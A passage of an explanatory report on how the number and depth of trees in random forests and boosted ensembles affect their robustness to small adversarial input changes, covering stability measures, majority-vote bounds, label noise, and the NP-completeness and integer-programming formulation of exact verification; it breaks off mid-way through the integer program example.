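# How the number and depth of trees affect the adversarial robustness of tree ensembles

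## Tree ensembles, small perturbations and the measures used

A tree ensemble is a machine-learning model that combines the predictions of many decision trees into one. The two main kinds, random forests and boosted trees, are popular for tabular data, such as loan records, network traffic or the features of web addresses. As with neural networks, a small, deliberate change to an input can often make a tree ensemble give a wrong answer. Adversarial robustness is a model's resistance to such changes.

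The size of an ensemble, B, is the number of decision trees it combines. Its depth, d, is the largest number of tests between the root of a tree, where every input starts, and a leaf, where it ends up. Adding trees or making them deeper could make an ensemble either harder or easier to fool. With more trees, an attacker has to mislead more of them at once, but every tree also adds places where a tiny change in the input makes the output jump. A larger ensemble might also have more or fewer inputs that it gets wrong and keeps getting wrong under every small change.

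### A decision tree as a set of boxes

A decision tree sorts an input by a series of tests. Each test compares one feature (one of the numbers that describe the input) with a fixed threshold, and the outcome determines which test comes next. The path ends at a leaf, which holds a score. Here is a tree of depth 2, with three tests on two features that both run from 0 to 1:

```
x1 < 0.5 ?
 ├─ yes:  x2 < 0.6 ?
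 │         ├─ yes:  leaf A, score -2
 │         └─ no:   leaf B, score +1
 └─ no:   x2 < 0.3 ?
           ├─ yes:  leaf C, score -1
           └─ no:   leaf D, score +2
```

A score above zero means class "plus" and a score below zero means class "minus". Because each test uses a single feature, the inputs that reach each leaf form a rectangle. Leaf A covers inputs with x1 below 0.5 and x2 below 0.6, and leaf D covers those with x1 at or above 0.5 and x2 at or above 0.3. The four rectangles fill the square without overlapping. With more features, the rectangles become boxes in more dimensions. *Abstract Interpretation of Decision Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Ranzato and Zanella, 2020) describes the leaves of a tree this way.

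The score is constant inside a box and can change only when the input crosses a threshold. An attacker therefore has to cross a threshold to change the class, but not every crossing changes it. The input (0.45, 0.40) lies in leaf A and gets class minus. Raising x1 by 0.05 moves it into leaf D, which has a score of +2, so the class becomes plus. The input (0.45, 0.10) is equally close to the same threshold, but crossing it leads to leaf C, whose score is also negative, so the class stays minus.

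Overlaying the boxes of all the trees in an ensemble produces a finer set of regions, and the ensemble's output is constant within each region. Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026) build their analysis on this fact in *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*. A tree of depth d has at most 2^d leaves, so increasing depth can quickly multiply the boxes of a single tree, while a larger B overlays more sets of boxes.

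### Forests average, boosting sums

A random forest grows each tree separately on a random sample of the training data, drawn with replacement, and usually picks each test from a random subset of the features. The trees therefore make partly different mistakes, and *Ensembles*, a guide to the Python library scikit-learn, explains that averaging their predictions cancels some of those mistakes. Some forests have each tree vote for one class, while others, including scikit-learn's *RandomForestClassifier*, average the trees' probabilities for each class and predict the class with the highest average.

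Boosting builds its trees one after another, each to correct the sum of those before it. Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, write the two-class model as

F(x) = f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + f_B(x),

and the sign of F(x) gives the class. If y is the true class, +1 or −1, then yF(x) is positive when the model is right. A common training rule, the exponential loss, gives each training example the weight exp(−yF(x)) when it fits the next tree. Examples that the current sum gets badly wrong thus carry the most weight.

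Averaging and summing differ little here, because an average is a sum divided by B, and dividing by B never changes which score is larger or whether a score is above zero. A finished forest and a finished boosted model have the same form, and Naik and colleagues note that their method for sums works on forests without modification. The two differ in how their trees are built, which is reason to expect an extra tree or an extra level of depth to affect them differently.

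It also explains why their usual dimensions differ so much. Forests use deep trees. Each tree overfits, meaning that it fits accidents of its own training sample, but averaging removes much of that noise. Boosting uses shallow trees, which are too simple to fit the data alone, but each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. The scikit-learn forest has 100 trees by default and no depth limit, so its trees keep splitting until every leaf holds training examples of a single class. Scikit-learn's *GradientBoostingClassifier* defaults to 100 rounds of trees of depth 3. XGBoost, another boosting library, has a default maximum depth of 6, and deeper trees make overfitting more likely, according to its documentation. A depth of 10 is therefore large for a boosted model but modest for a forest.

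Tree counts are also hard to compare across ensembles. According to scikit-learn's documentation, more trees are better in a forest, but the gains fade beyond some number. In boosting, B interacts with the learning rate, a factor that shrinks each tree's contribution, so a smaller rate needs more trees to reach the same training error. A thousand boosted trees at a low rate may fit the data no more closely than a hundred at a higher one. With more than two classes, boosting in scikit-learn also grows one tree per class in every round, so 100 rounds on ten classes produce 1,000 trees.

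Boosting can keep changing a model long after the model has stopped making training errors. Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman (2009) show this in their chapter *Boosting and Additive Trees* with simulated data and trees of depth one. Training error reached zero after about 250 rounds, but the exponential loss and the error on new data both kept falling.

### Perturbations and the smallest harmful one

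A perturbation of size epsilon changes every feature by at most epsilon. In symbols, the new input x′ must satisfy

max |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ epsilon,

where the maximum runs over all features i. This way of measuring distance is the l-infinity norm. All features may move at once, so the allowed inputs form a cube around x, and the attacker's question is whether any part of that cube reaches a region with a different class.

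Among other norms, L0 is the number of changed features, L1 is the sum of the sizes of the changes, and L2 is straight-line distance. For the input (0.45, 0.10) in the small tree, the smallest change that reaches class plus under l-infinity raises x1 by 0.05 and x2 by 0.20, into leaf D. Its size is 0.20 under l-infinity, 0.25 under L1 and about 0.21 under L2. The best attack under L0 changes only one feature, raising x2 by 0.50 to reach leaf B. Every epsilon below refers to l-infinity unless another norm is named.

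Papers measure epsilon in different units, so their percentages can't be compared without first comparing the perturbations. Ranzato and Zanella use MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images, and let each pixel change by one step on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. Andriushchenko and Hein report MNIST results for changes of 0.3 of the full brightness range, more than 70 times as large. Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, also go up to 0.3, but on cybersecurity data whose features they have rescaled, so 0.3 means 0.3 standard deviations.

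The minimal perturbation is the smallest change that makes the model misclassify a given input. Andriushchenko and Hein define it as the solution of an optimisation problem:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to yF(x + δ) ≤ 0 and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ,

where δ is the change, n is the number of features, and the second condition keeps every feature in its valid range. An input that the model already gets wrong has a minimal perturbation of zero. In the small tree, if minus is the true class, the minimal perturbation is 0.05 for (0.45, 0.40) and 0.20 for (0.45, 0.10).

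Suppose the ensemble adds the scores of the first tree and a second tree, which has one test, x2 < 0.5, with a score of −3 for yes and +1 for no. The input (0.45, 0.40) starts at −2 − 3 = −5. Moving x1 to 0.50 brings the sum only to 2 − 3 = −1, still class minus, so the attacker must also raise x2 to 0.50. The minimal perturbation doubles to 0.10. If the second tree instead tests x1 < 0.47, with −1 for yes and +3 for no, the input starts at −3, and moving x1 to 0.47 is enough to bring the sum to −2 + 3 = +1. The minimal perturbation drops to 0.02. Whether adding trees raises or lowers robustness therefore depends on which trees the training produces.

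Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, were the first to measure minimal perturbations for tree ensembles. They used integer programming on the task of telling a handwritten 2 from a 6. Their boosted model (1,000 trees of depth 4) and their forest (80 trees, up to 22 deep) were as accurate as the neural network and the other nonlinear models they tested, but more brittle than all the other models under all four norms.

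The robustness of a whole model can be measured by its robust test error, which is the share of test inputs whose minimal perturbation is at most a fixed epsilon. This share includes inputs that the model misclassifies without any perturbation, so the robust test error is never lower than the ordinary test error.

Exact verification proves, for each input, whether any allowed perturbation changes the prediction. A heuristic attack only searches for such a perturbation and can miss one that exists. Attacks therefore give a lower bound on the robust test error, and a weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is.

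Rajhans and Khawarev attacked an XGBoost model of 200 trees, at most 6 deep, that detects phishing addresses with 98.1% accuracy. One attack, ZOO, estimates which way to push each feature by changing it slightly and watching the output. The output is constant inside a box, so ZOO got almost no information, and accuracy averaged over all perturbation sizes up to 0.3 stayed at 98.0%. Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps the ones that help, lowered the same average to 36.2%.

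### Stability and the four shares

Robust test error counts both inputs that an attacker can cause the model to misclassify and inputs that it misclassifies without an attack. Ranzato and Zanella use stability to separate the two. An input is stable when the model assigns the same class to it and to every allowed perturbation of it, whether or not that class is correct. A tie makes an input unstable. In one of their examples, a forest of 100 trees recognises an image of a 7, but the image is not stable because changes of one brightness step lead the forest to score 2 and 7 equally.

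Crossing stability with correctness gives four shares of the test set:

- Robustness is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly and that are stable.
- Fragility is the share that it classifies correctly but that are not stable.
- Consistent misclassification is the share that it classifies wrongly and that are stable.
- Breakage is the share that it classifies wrongly and that are not stable.

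Suppose a test set has ten inputs. The model gets eight right, and five of those are stable. It gets two wrong, and one of those is stable.

| | Stable | Not stable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 5 (robustness 50%) | 3 (fragility 30%) | 8 (accuracy 80%) |
| Wrong | 1 (consistent misclassification 10%) | 1 (breakage 10%) | 2 (test error 20%) |
| Total | 6 (stability 60%) | 4 | 10 |

Accuracy is robustness plus fragility, and stability is robustness plus consistent misclassification. The robust test error is everything except robustness, here 50%.

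Stability alone can be misleading. A model that answers "7" to every image is perfectly stable, but on ten equally common digits its accuracy and robustness are both 10% and its consistent misclassification is 90%. So when a change in B or d raises stability, one still has to check whether robustness or consistent misclassification grew. Breakage measures errors that some small change alters, but not necessarily corrects. With more than two classes, a small change may only move a misclassified input from one wrong class to another.

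Papers on this topic use "vulnerability" in two senses. Ranzato and Zanella use it for the share of inputs that are misclassified and stable. Most other writers, including Rajhans and Khawarev, use it in the everyday sense, for how easily an attack succeeds. "Vulnerability falls as the forest grows" can therefore mean that attacks succeed less often or that fewer errors resist every small change, and either could be true without the other. From here on, this report uses "consistent misclassification" for the narrow sense and "susceptibility" for the everyday one. Naik and colleagues call a model "sensitive" if two inputs anywhere in the input space differ only in certain chosen features and yet get clearly different outputs, whereas stability concerns only the neighbourhood of a given input.

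## What theory predicts for more trees and for deeper trees

The usual case for large ensembles is that a majority of many imperfect voters is more reliable than any one of them. This reasoning extends to attacks if the trees fail independently of one another. Suppose an attack makes each of B trees wrong with probability p, where p is below one half. The ensemble takes a majority vote, and B is odd, so there are no ties. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent random quantities, then gives

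P(majority wrong) ≤ exp(−2B(1/2 − p)²).

With p = 0.3, the bound is 41% for 11 trees, 0.03% for 101 trees and practically zero for 1,001. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves a slightly tighter bound, (2√(p(1 − p)))^B, which gives 0.015% for 101 trees. If p is above one half, the inequality reverses, and adding trees makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

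### One change against every tree

The assumption that trees err independently fits attacks poorly, because every tree receives the same perturbed input and the attacker picks the change that misleads the most trees at once. Trees trained on the same data also tend to test the same informative features, often at nearly the same thresholds.

Suppose a forest has 101 trees, and 70 of them classify an input correctly. An attacker has to flip 20 of those votes to make the forest wrong, which leaves 50 trees right and 51 wrong. If many of the trees test the same feature, changing it might flip 25 correct votes, which is more than enough. Growing ten times as many trees in the same way doesn't help, because about 700 of the 1,010 trees are right at first and the same change flips about 250 of them, leaving a minority of about 450. Extra trees help only if they reduce the *share* of votes that one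 change can flip, so they have to rely on other features or thresholds.

Hsu and colleagues also prove a bound for trees whose failures are correlated. If the correlation between any two trees' failures is at most ρ, the probability that the majority is wrong is at most

p(1 − p)[1 + (B − 1)ρ] / (p(1 − p)[1 + (B − 1)ρ] + B(1/2 − p)²).

This bound no longer falls to zero as B grows. With p = 0.3 and a correlation of only 0.05, it is 24% for 101 trees and 21% for 1,001, and it never goes below 20.8%. With a correlation of 0.2, it stays above 51%, compared with a 30% failure rate for a single tree. An upper bound that stops falling doesn't prove that the failure rate itself stops falling, but it could. For example, if one feature controls most of the votes for a tenth of all inputs, those inputs remain open to attack however many similar trees the forest has.

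Hsu and colleagues measured how much trees share their weaknesses, using Rashomon sets. A Rashomon set contains all the models of some type that fit the same data almost as well as the best one. Their sets contained decision trees at most 5 deep for six tabular datasets on subjects such as loan default and repeat arrest, with between 100,000 and 1.5 million trees per dataset on average. They computed perturbations of size 0.1 that fooled the best tree and gave the same perturbed inputs to all the others. Trees whose predictions on ordinary data differed more from the best tree's kept more of their accuracy. The rank correlation was positive on all six datasets and above 0.7 on four.

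Part of this pattern is mathematically necessary. The error rates of two trees on the attacked inputs can differ by at most the share of those inputs on which the trees disagree, so a near copy of the attacked tree fails almost as often. The measurements also show that disagreement on ordinary inputs is a usable but imperfect guide to disagreement under attack. On two of the datasets, some trees that agreed with the best tree on every ordinary input still resisted the attack.

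Hsu and colleagues then attacked up to ten trees at once, choosing trees that disagreed strongly and searching for changes that fooled all of them. The more trees the attack had to fool, the less it lowered their accuracy. An ordinary forest is easier to attack because the attacker needs to fool only a majority of the trees. Its trees are also trained on random samples of the data rather than chosen because they disagree. The experiments support the idea that diversity limits a shared attack, but they don't measure how much robustness an ordinary forest gains from another hundred trees.

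### Separate features for separate trees

One way to restore a guarantee is to stop the trees from sharing features. *Feature Partitioning for Robust Tree Ensembles and their Certification in Adversarial Scenarios* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2020) considers an attacker who can change at most b features, each by any amount (an L0 attack). Its algorithm randomly splits the features into 2b + 1 groups of nearly equal size and trains one tree on each group. Each feature affects at most one tree, so changing b features alters at most b trees and leaves at least b + 1 unchanged. Repeating this r times with new random splits gives r(2b + 1) trees, of which the attacker can alter at most rb.

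This guarantee is published, and its proof is the count just given. It ensures only that most trees keep their predictions, which may be wrong. If W trees are wrong on an input before the attack, then by the same count at least r(b + 1) − W are still right afterwards. This is more than half of the forest only when W is below r/2, which means fewer than one tree in six for b = 1 and fewer than one in 22 for b = 5.

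Against a weaker attacker, a finer split lets the ensemble tolerate many more wrong trees. Suppose 70 of 99 trees are right and the attacker changes one feature. With b = 1 there are 33 rounds, so the change can affect 33 trees and may leave only 37 right. With b = 5 there are nine rounds, so it can affect only nine trees, and at least 61 stay right. This explains why Calzavara and colleagues often got better results by preparing for a stronger attacker than the one they tested.

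They compared the method with an ordinary random forest and with random subspaces, an older method that trains each tree on a random selection of features, which can overlap with other trees' selections. The forests had about 100 trees for the spam and breast cancer data and about 300 for the wine data. The percentages below are accuracies when an attacker changes zero, one or two features.

| Dataset | Method | No change | One feature | Two features |
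|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Random forest | 96% | 58% | 18% |
| | Random subspaces | 90% | 82% | 70% |
| | Partitioned, b = 1 | 93% | 81% | 34% |
| | Partitioned, b = 5 | 86% | 83% | 77% |
| Wine | Random forest | 98% | 87% | 15% |
| | Random subspaces | 97% | 92% | 71% |
| | Partitioned, b = 1 | 98% | 89% | 51% |
| | Partitioned, b = 5 | 95% | 92% | 79% |
| Breast cancer | Random forest | 96% | 91% | 80% |
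| | Random subspaces | 96% | 92% | 87% |
| | Partitioned, b = 1 | 97% | 91% | 67% |
| | Partitioned, b = 5 | 95% | 93% | 90% |

The ordinary forest is very fragile on two of the three datasets even though it has 100 or 300 trees. Random subspaces, which have no guarantee, already provide most of the improvement on those two. Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2021) point out in *Feature partitioning for robust tree ensembles and their certification in adversarial scenarios*, the journal version of the work, that in the worst case one feature could appear in every tree of a random-subspace ensemble. A partition can also be too coarse for the attacker. With b = 1, two changed features can affect two thirds of the trees, and on the breast cancer data the partitioned forest then did worse than the ordinary one.

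Some of the difference could come from the trees' smaller size rather than from their features. The partitioned and random-subspace trees had at most 8 leaves, the limit that worked best in tuning, while the ordinary forest's trees had no limit.

More rounds helped up to a point. On the breast cancer data with b = 3, accuracy against two changed features was 85.1% with one round (7 trees), 89.7% with 15 rounds (105 trees) and 90.2% with 30 rounds (210 trees).

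However, each tree has fewer features to learn from. With b = 5 a tree gets one eleventh of them, and on the spam data accuracy without an attack fell to 86%, ten points below the ordinary forest. The breast cancer data has only about 15 informative features, which is fewer than two per group at b = 5. The method suits images better, because many pixels carry information about the digit. On MNIST tasks that distinguish two digits, Calzavara and colleagues could still certify reasonable accuracy when the attacker changed more than 20 pixels.

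The guarantee also depends on the L0 norm. An L-infinity perturbation may change every feature, so it can affect every tree, however the features are divided among the trees.

### A growing forest approaches a limit

Once the training data are fixed, the trees of a random forest are independent, because each comes from its own random choices. The majority-vote bound therefore holds at any single location x′, with p(x′) as the chance that a newly grown tree is wrong there. This chance depends on the data and on how the trees are grown, but not on the number of trees, B. If p(x′) is above one half somewhere in the cube of allowed perturbations, adding trees makes an attack at that location more likely to succeed. If p(x′) is safely below one half everywhere in the cube, a large enough forest will almost certainly resist attack.

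A short derivation extends this to the whole forest. A finite training set has finitely many random samples, and standard trees place their thresholds halfway between neighbouring training values, so only finitely many different trees can arise. By the law of large numbers, each possible tree's share of the forest approaches its probability as trees are added. At every location, the forest's average vote differs from its limit by at most the sum of the differences between these shares and probabilities. The vote therefore converges everywhere at once, including at the locations an attacker would choose. Leo Breiman used the law of large numbers in his 2001 paper on random forests to show that their error on new data converges, and convergence at all locations together extends that result to attacks. The exception is an input for which the limiting vote is exactly tied somewhere within the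 attacker's reach, which can keep switching between stable and unstable.

The vote share converges fairly quickly as trees are added. For a fixed input, its standard deviation with B trees is at most 0.5/√B, which is 5 percentage points for 100 trees and 1.6 for 1,000. Beyond a few hundred trees, adding more should change whether an input is robust only if an allowed perturbation can bring the vote close to a tie. Theory therefore predicts that robustness levels off, but not whether it rises or falls before then.

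Both can happen in the same forest. In *Overfitting or perfect fitting?*, Belkin, Hsu and Mitra (2018) describe a forest on a line with one training point of each class, here placed at 0 (class minus) and 1 (class plus). Each tree has one threshold, drawn uniformly between the two points, and predicts minus below it and plus above it. They observe that, with infinitely many trees, the average output becomes a straight line from one point to the other, so the class changes at 0.5. In this limit, an input at 0.2 whose true class is minus has a minimal perturbation of 0.3. The table gives the probability that a forest of a given size classifies this input correctly under every perturbation, calculated from the binomial distribution.

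| Perturbation size | 1 tree | 101 trees | 1,001 trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 60% | about 98% | nearly 100% |
| 0.35 | 45% | about 16% | below 0.1% |

Adding trees makes a forest more robust to the smaller perturbation but less robust to the larger one. Averaging removes the chance effect of a single well or badly placed threshold, leaving the behavior that the forest approaches as the number of trees grows.

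The limit can also be worse than the individual trees. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2023) gives an example with two linear classifiers, whose scores are x1 + x2 and x1 − x2. Both choose class 1 when their score is at least zero. The data are two equally common points, (−1, 2) and (−1, −2), both in class 1. The first classifier gives them scores of 1 and −3, and the second gives −3 and 1, so each classifier gets exactly one point right. That point stays correct under any perturbation with an L2 size below about 0.71, so each classifier has a robust error of 50% against such perturbations. The average of the two scores is x1, which is −1 at both points, so the averaged classifier has a robust error of 100%.

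In this example, the average is wrong even without a perturbation, because the wrong classifier is always more confident than the right one. Trees can fail in the same way. Suppose two trees of depth one both test x2 < 0. The first gives −3 for yes and +1 for no, and the second gives +1 for yes and −3 for no. Their sum is −2 everywhere. Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that picking one classifier at random for each prediction can't be worse than using the worst classifier. They add that averaging has no such guarantee, but that this doesn't make it inherently more vulnerable.

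### Boosting has no such guarantee

The argument for a limit fails for boosted trees. Each tree depends on the ones before it, so the trees aren't repeated draws from a fixed distribution and the law of large numbers doesn't apply. Extra boosting rounds can keep moving the decision boundary in either direction.

AdaBoost, the original boosting algorithm, is a partial exception. Breiman conjectured that it eventually behaves as if it were drawing trees at random from a fixed distribution. *Explaining the Success of AdaBoost and Random Forests as Interpolating Classifiers* (Wyner, Olson and colleagues, 2015) reports that Belanich and Ortiz later proved that certain averages converge over the rounds of an idealised AdaBoost, which always finds the best possible tree for the current weights. This proof does not provide a guarantee for the boosting libraries in common use, where each tree's size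 and contribution depend on settings such as the learning rate.

Boosting tends to raise the margin yF(x), the amount by which the score favours the true class, but a larger margin does not necessarily make a tree ensemble more robust. In a linear classifier the margin does indicate robustness, because the distance to the decision boundary is the size of the score divided by the length of the weight vector. A tree's score is flat inside each box, so it has no slope that could convert the margin into a distance. For example, suppose a tree has a single threshold at 0.5 and the input is 0.49. If boosting adds the same tree a hundred times, the margin grows a hundredfold, but the minimal perturbation stays at 0.01.

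Dividing the margin by the total weight of the trees removes this growth, but it still doesn't give a distance. If each tree votes +1 or −1 and the normalised margin is m, the attacker has to flip trees with at least m/2 of the total weight. In the forest of 101 equal trees with 70 correct, m is 39/101, so the attacker has to flip 20 trees (19.5 rounded up). Those trees might have 20 separate thresholds far from the input or all share one threshold close to it.

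### Deeper trees have smaller boxes

The limit of a forest depends on depth because depth changes the trees themselves. The simplest effect is geometric, since a deeper tree can cut a feature into smaller cells. If a tree of depth d cuts a feature that runs from 0 to 1 into 2^d equal cells, each cell has width 2^−d. A random point is then on average a quarter of that width, or 2^−(d+2), from the nearest border, if the two ends of the range count as borders. This mean distance is 0.031 at depth 3 and 0.00024 at depth 10.

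With more features, the boxes shrink more slowly. If a tree of depth 10 cuts each of ten features once, at 0.5, the nearest threshold is on average 0.5/11, or about 0.045, away. That's almost 200 times as far as when all ten levels cut the same feature. Real trees are less regular than either example because they cut informative features more often and place their thresholds where the classes meet.

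A nearby cell border reduces robustness only if the predicted class changes there. If every cell below 0.5 predicts minus and every cell above it predicts plus, a random point is on average 0.25 from a change of class, whatever the depth. If neighbouring cells alternate between classes, the mean distance is 2^−(d+2). Greater depth therefore reduces robustness to the extent that the extra leaves predict a different class from their neighbours.

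A few disagreeing leaves can greatly increase the robust error. Suppose a tree of depth 10 is right on the whole line except for 20 leaves that are well apart from each other. Each leaf has a width of about 0.001, so the tree is wrong on 2% of the line. With perturbations of size 0.01, every point within 0.01 of a wrong leaf is fragile. This adds 0.02 per leaf, or 40% of the line in total, so the robust error is 42%, compared with an ordinary error of 2%.

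A misclassified input is stable only if the model predicts the same wrong class throughout the cube around it, which has sides of 2·epsilon. A wrong box contains no such inputs if it is narrower than 2·epsilon in at least one feature and its neighbours on either side in that feature predict correctly, so all its errors are breakage. The 20 wrong leaves above therefore produce no consistent misclassification. A shallow tree that is too simple to follow the true boundary can be wrong over a wide area, and many of the inputs in that area will stay wrong. Depth should therefore reduce consistent misclassification where it corrects these wide errors, but it may add fragility and breakage elsewhere.

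### A mislabelled training point

Isolated wrong leaves often come from noise in the training labels. Suppose one of N training examples has the wrong label and all its neighbours have the right one. If each tree is trained on N examples drawn at random with replacement, its sample contains the mislabelled example with probability 1 − (1 − 1/N)^N, which is about 63.2% for large N. Each leaf of a fully grown tree holds a single class, so if no other example has identical features, every such tree whose sample contains the mislabelled example reproduces the wrong label at that point. In a very large forest, at least 63.2% of the trees are wrong there.

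Adding trees makes the mistake more likely. By the majority-vote bound, the true label has at most a 3% chance of getting at least half the votes with 100 trees, and at most about a 3 in 100 million chance with 500. Wyner and colleagues argue more generally that as trees are added to a forest, each training point almost certainly appears in most of the samples, so the forest gives that point its training label.

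Larger leaves mostly remove the problem. Suppose a shallower tree puts the mislabelled example in a leaf with nine correctly labelled ones. The leaf predicts the majority class, which is the true one. The random sample may contain the mislabelled example several times, but it would need to fill six of the leaf's ten places to change the prediction, and fewer than one sample in a thousand contains a given example that often. Averaging over many such trees then gives the right answer at the point itself. In this example, whether averaging removes the error depends on the depth of the trees or the minimum leaf size.

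On a line with training points spaced s apart, the trees' thresholds determine how far the error spreads around the mislabelled point. A tree whose sample contains the mislabelled point and both its neighbours puts its thresholds halfway between them, so it is wrong over a width of s. If a neighbour is missing from the sample, the wrong region extends further on that side. But only about 23% of samples contain the mislabelled point and lack a particular neighbour, so most trees vote correctly in that extended region. The forest in the limit is therefore wrong in the central cell of width s and right just outside it.

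### How much space the noise takes up, and how close it is

This trimming is more powerful with two or more features. Wyner and colleagues plotted a forest in which the regions that single trees misclassified because of mislabelled points were often long, thin strips. The strips differed from tree to tree, and the forest's vote was wrong only where enough of them overlapped. Wyner and colleagues argue that this is why forests and boosted deep trees predict well on new data even though they interpolate, meaning they fit every training label, including the wrong ones.

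They tested the idea on pure noise. They spread 400 training points evenly over a square and gave a random 80 of them the label minus, although plus was the best prediction everywhere. Three interpolating methods gave very different results:

- The nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training point, predicted plus on 79% of the square.
- AdaBoost, with 100 trees at most 8 deep, predicted plus on 87%.
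- A random forest of 500 trees predicted plus on 94%.

In a second test, the best prediction depended on whether a point was inside or outside a circle, and noise made an error of 10% unavoidable. The forest and AdaBoost, each with 500 trees, had errors of about 13%. A single pruned tree had an error of 18% because it was too simple to follow the circle. Depth thus helped to capture the real pattern, and averaging limited its drawbacks.

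Wyner and colleagues also explain why boosting very shallow trees can spread noise. A sum of depth-one trees can't change its prediction in one small box alone, because each threshold affects a whole row or column of the space. If such a model fits every wrong label, it also makes errors where the affected rows and columns cross. In their two-feature example with 25% noise, these errors cover about 6% of the space. A model that confines each error to its own small square has errors on only 1.25% of the space with 20 training points, and less as the data grow. They conclude that boosting should use large trees and many rounds. The argument doesn't apply to a shallow model that stops early and leaves the wrong labels unfitted.

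All these results measure how much of the input space a model gets wrong, which suits ordinary test inputs, but an attacker cares about the distance to the nearest error. In the pure-noise test, a perturbation of size 0.05 can reach anywhere in a square with sides of 0.1, which contains about four of the 400 training points. Each point has a 20% chance of being mislabelled, so the chance that at least one is mislabelled is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. Although the forest is right on 94% of the input space, an attacker can reach a wrong prediction from well over half of it with a change of 0.05. For a perturbation of size 0.1, the chance of having a mislabelled point within reach is about 97%.

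Belkin, Hsu and Mitra prove a general theorem of this kind. It covers any classifier that fits all its training labels, provided that every location has some chance of a wrong label and that training points can fall anywhere in a bounded space. For any distance, however small, if there is enough training data then with high probability every point lies within that distance of an error, meaning a place where the classifier disagrees with the best possible one. The proof covers the space with finitely many small balls. With enough data, every ball contains at least one mislabelled training point, and the classifier reproduces its wrong label. The total volume of the errors still shrinks towards zero if the classifier approaches the best possible one as the data grow. Ordinary error can thus become almost as low as possible while an attacker can fool the model nearly everywhere.

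The theorem concerns the amount of training data and doesn't directly involve B or d. It applies to a forest whose trees are deep enough and numerous enough to reproduce every training label. Limiting the depth removes that condition, so the theorem no longer implies that the forest must fail, though the forest may still not be robust. Belkin and colleagues conjecture that the weakness may be general among interpolating methods, and note that some local methods that don't interpolate can resist certain attacks.

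With many features, it can be impossible to collect enough data. Covering a space of 20 features, each running from 0 to 1, with cubes that extend 0.1 in every direction takes 5²⁰ cubes, or about 95 trillion. Wyner and colleagues also ran their pure-noise test with 20 features and 5,000 training points, 1,000 of them mislabelled. A cube around a random input has to extend about 0.35 in every direction, and more near the edges, to contain one mislabelled point on average. The wrong boxes around those points may extend towards the input, so the nearest error could be much closer than the nearest mislabelled point. Its distance depends on the particular trees and can only be found by searching their boxes.

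## How the smallest harmful change is found, and how size limits the search

Finding the nearest error in a single tree takes one pass through the leaves. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) measures how far the input lies outside each leaf's box along every feature, counting zero if the feature is already in range. The largest of these gaps is the l-infinity distance to the leaf, and the minimal perturbation is the distance to the nearest leaf of another class. For the input (0.45, 0.10) in the small example tree, the nearest such leaf is D, at a distance of 0.20. The work is proportional to the number of nodes, so even a tree of depth 20, with up to about a million leaves, is easy to check.

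This shortcut doesn't work for an ensemble, because its predicted class depends on the sum of the trees' scores. The attacker needs one leaf from each tree, chosen so that the leaves' total score gives the wrong class and their boxes share a point the attacker can reach.

### Too many combinations to list

An ensemble of B trees of depth d has up to 2^(dB) combinations of leaves, one from each tree. For 20 trees of depth 10, that's 2^200, or about 10^60. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2019) point out in *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* that many of these combinations are impossible. For example, no input can reach both a leaf that requires a feature to be at most 0 and a leaf that requires the same feature to be above 5. Their tool, VoTE, works through the trees one at a time and drops a combination as soon as no input can reach all of its leaves.

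How much this saves depends on how often the trees test the same features. On simulated vehicle-collision data with six features, the number of possible combinations stayed far below 2^(dB), and each added tree increased it by a smaller factor than the one before. On MNIST, with 784 pixels, the growth did not appear to slow. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani stopped the unfinished computation for just five trees of depth 10 after 72 hours.

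That computation covered the whole input space. Verification for a fixed epsilon is easier because it needs only the leaves whose boxes overlap the cube around the input. If none of a tree's thresholds fall inside that cube, the tree contributes a constant score, however deep it is.

### Why no method is fast for every ensemble

Kantchelian and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so a proposed solution is quick to check, but no method can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. The proof turns 3-SAT, a known hard problem, into a question about trees. The task in 3-SAT is to decide whether the variables in a list of clauses, such as "u or not v or w", can be set to true or false so that every clause is true.

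Each variable in the 3-SAT problem becomes a feature, which counts as true when it is above 0.5. Each clause becomes a tree of depth 3 that tests the clause's three variables in turn. Exactly one path makes the clause false. With m clauses, that path's leaf scores −m and all other leaves score +1. If every clause is true, the ensemble's total is m. If any clause is false, the total is at most (m − 1) − m = −1. An input with a positive score therefore exists exactly when the 3-SAT problem has a solution.

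Depth 3 is thus enough to make the problem hard if the number of trees can grow, and so is depth 2. The argument for depth 2 uses MAX-2-SAT, another NP-complete problem, which is to decide whether some assignment of true and false values to the variables makes at least k of a list of two-variable clauses true. A tree of depth 2 can score 1 for a true clause and 0 for a false one, and subtracting k − 1/2 from the total makes it positive exactly when at least k clauses are true.

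These are worst cases, and Kantchelian and colleagues note that the ensembles that ordinary training produces may be easier.

### The integer program

Their exact method describes the ensemble as a mixed-integer linear program. Such a program minimises a linear quantity under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to 0 or 1. It has three kinds of variable:

- A predicate variable p for each distinct test, equal to 1 if the changed input passes it. Trees that contain the same test share the variable.
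- A leaf variable l for each leaf, equal to 1 if the changed input ends there.
- A single bound b, the size of the change in the l-infinity norm.

For the small example tree and the input (0.45, 0.40), let p1, p2 and p3 stand for the tests x1 < 0.5, x2 < 0.6 and x2 < 0.3. The program is:

```
minimise b, subject to

0.05(1 − p1) ≤ b                  change needed in x1
0.10 p3 + 0.20(1 − p2) ≤ b        change needed in x2
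p3 ≤ p2                           x2 < 0.3 implies x2 < 0.6
lA + lB + lC + lD = 1             exactly one leaf
lA + lB = p1 = 1 − (lC + lD)      first test
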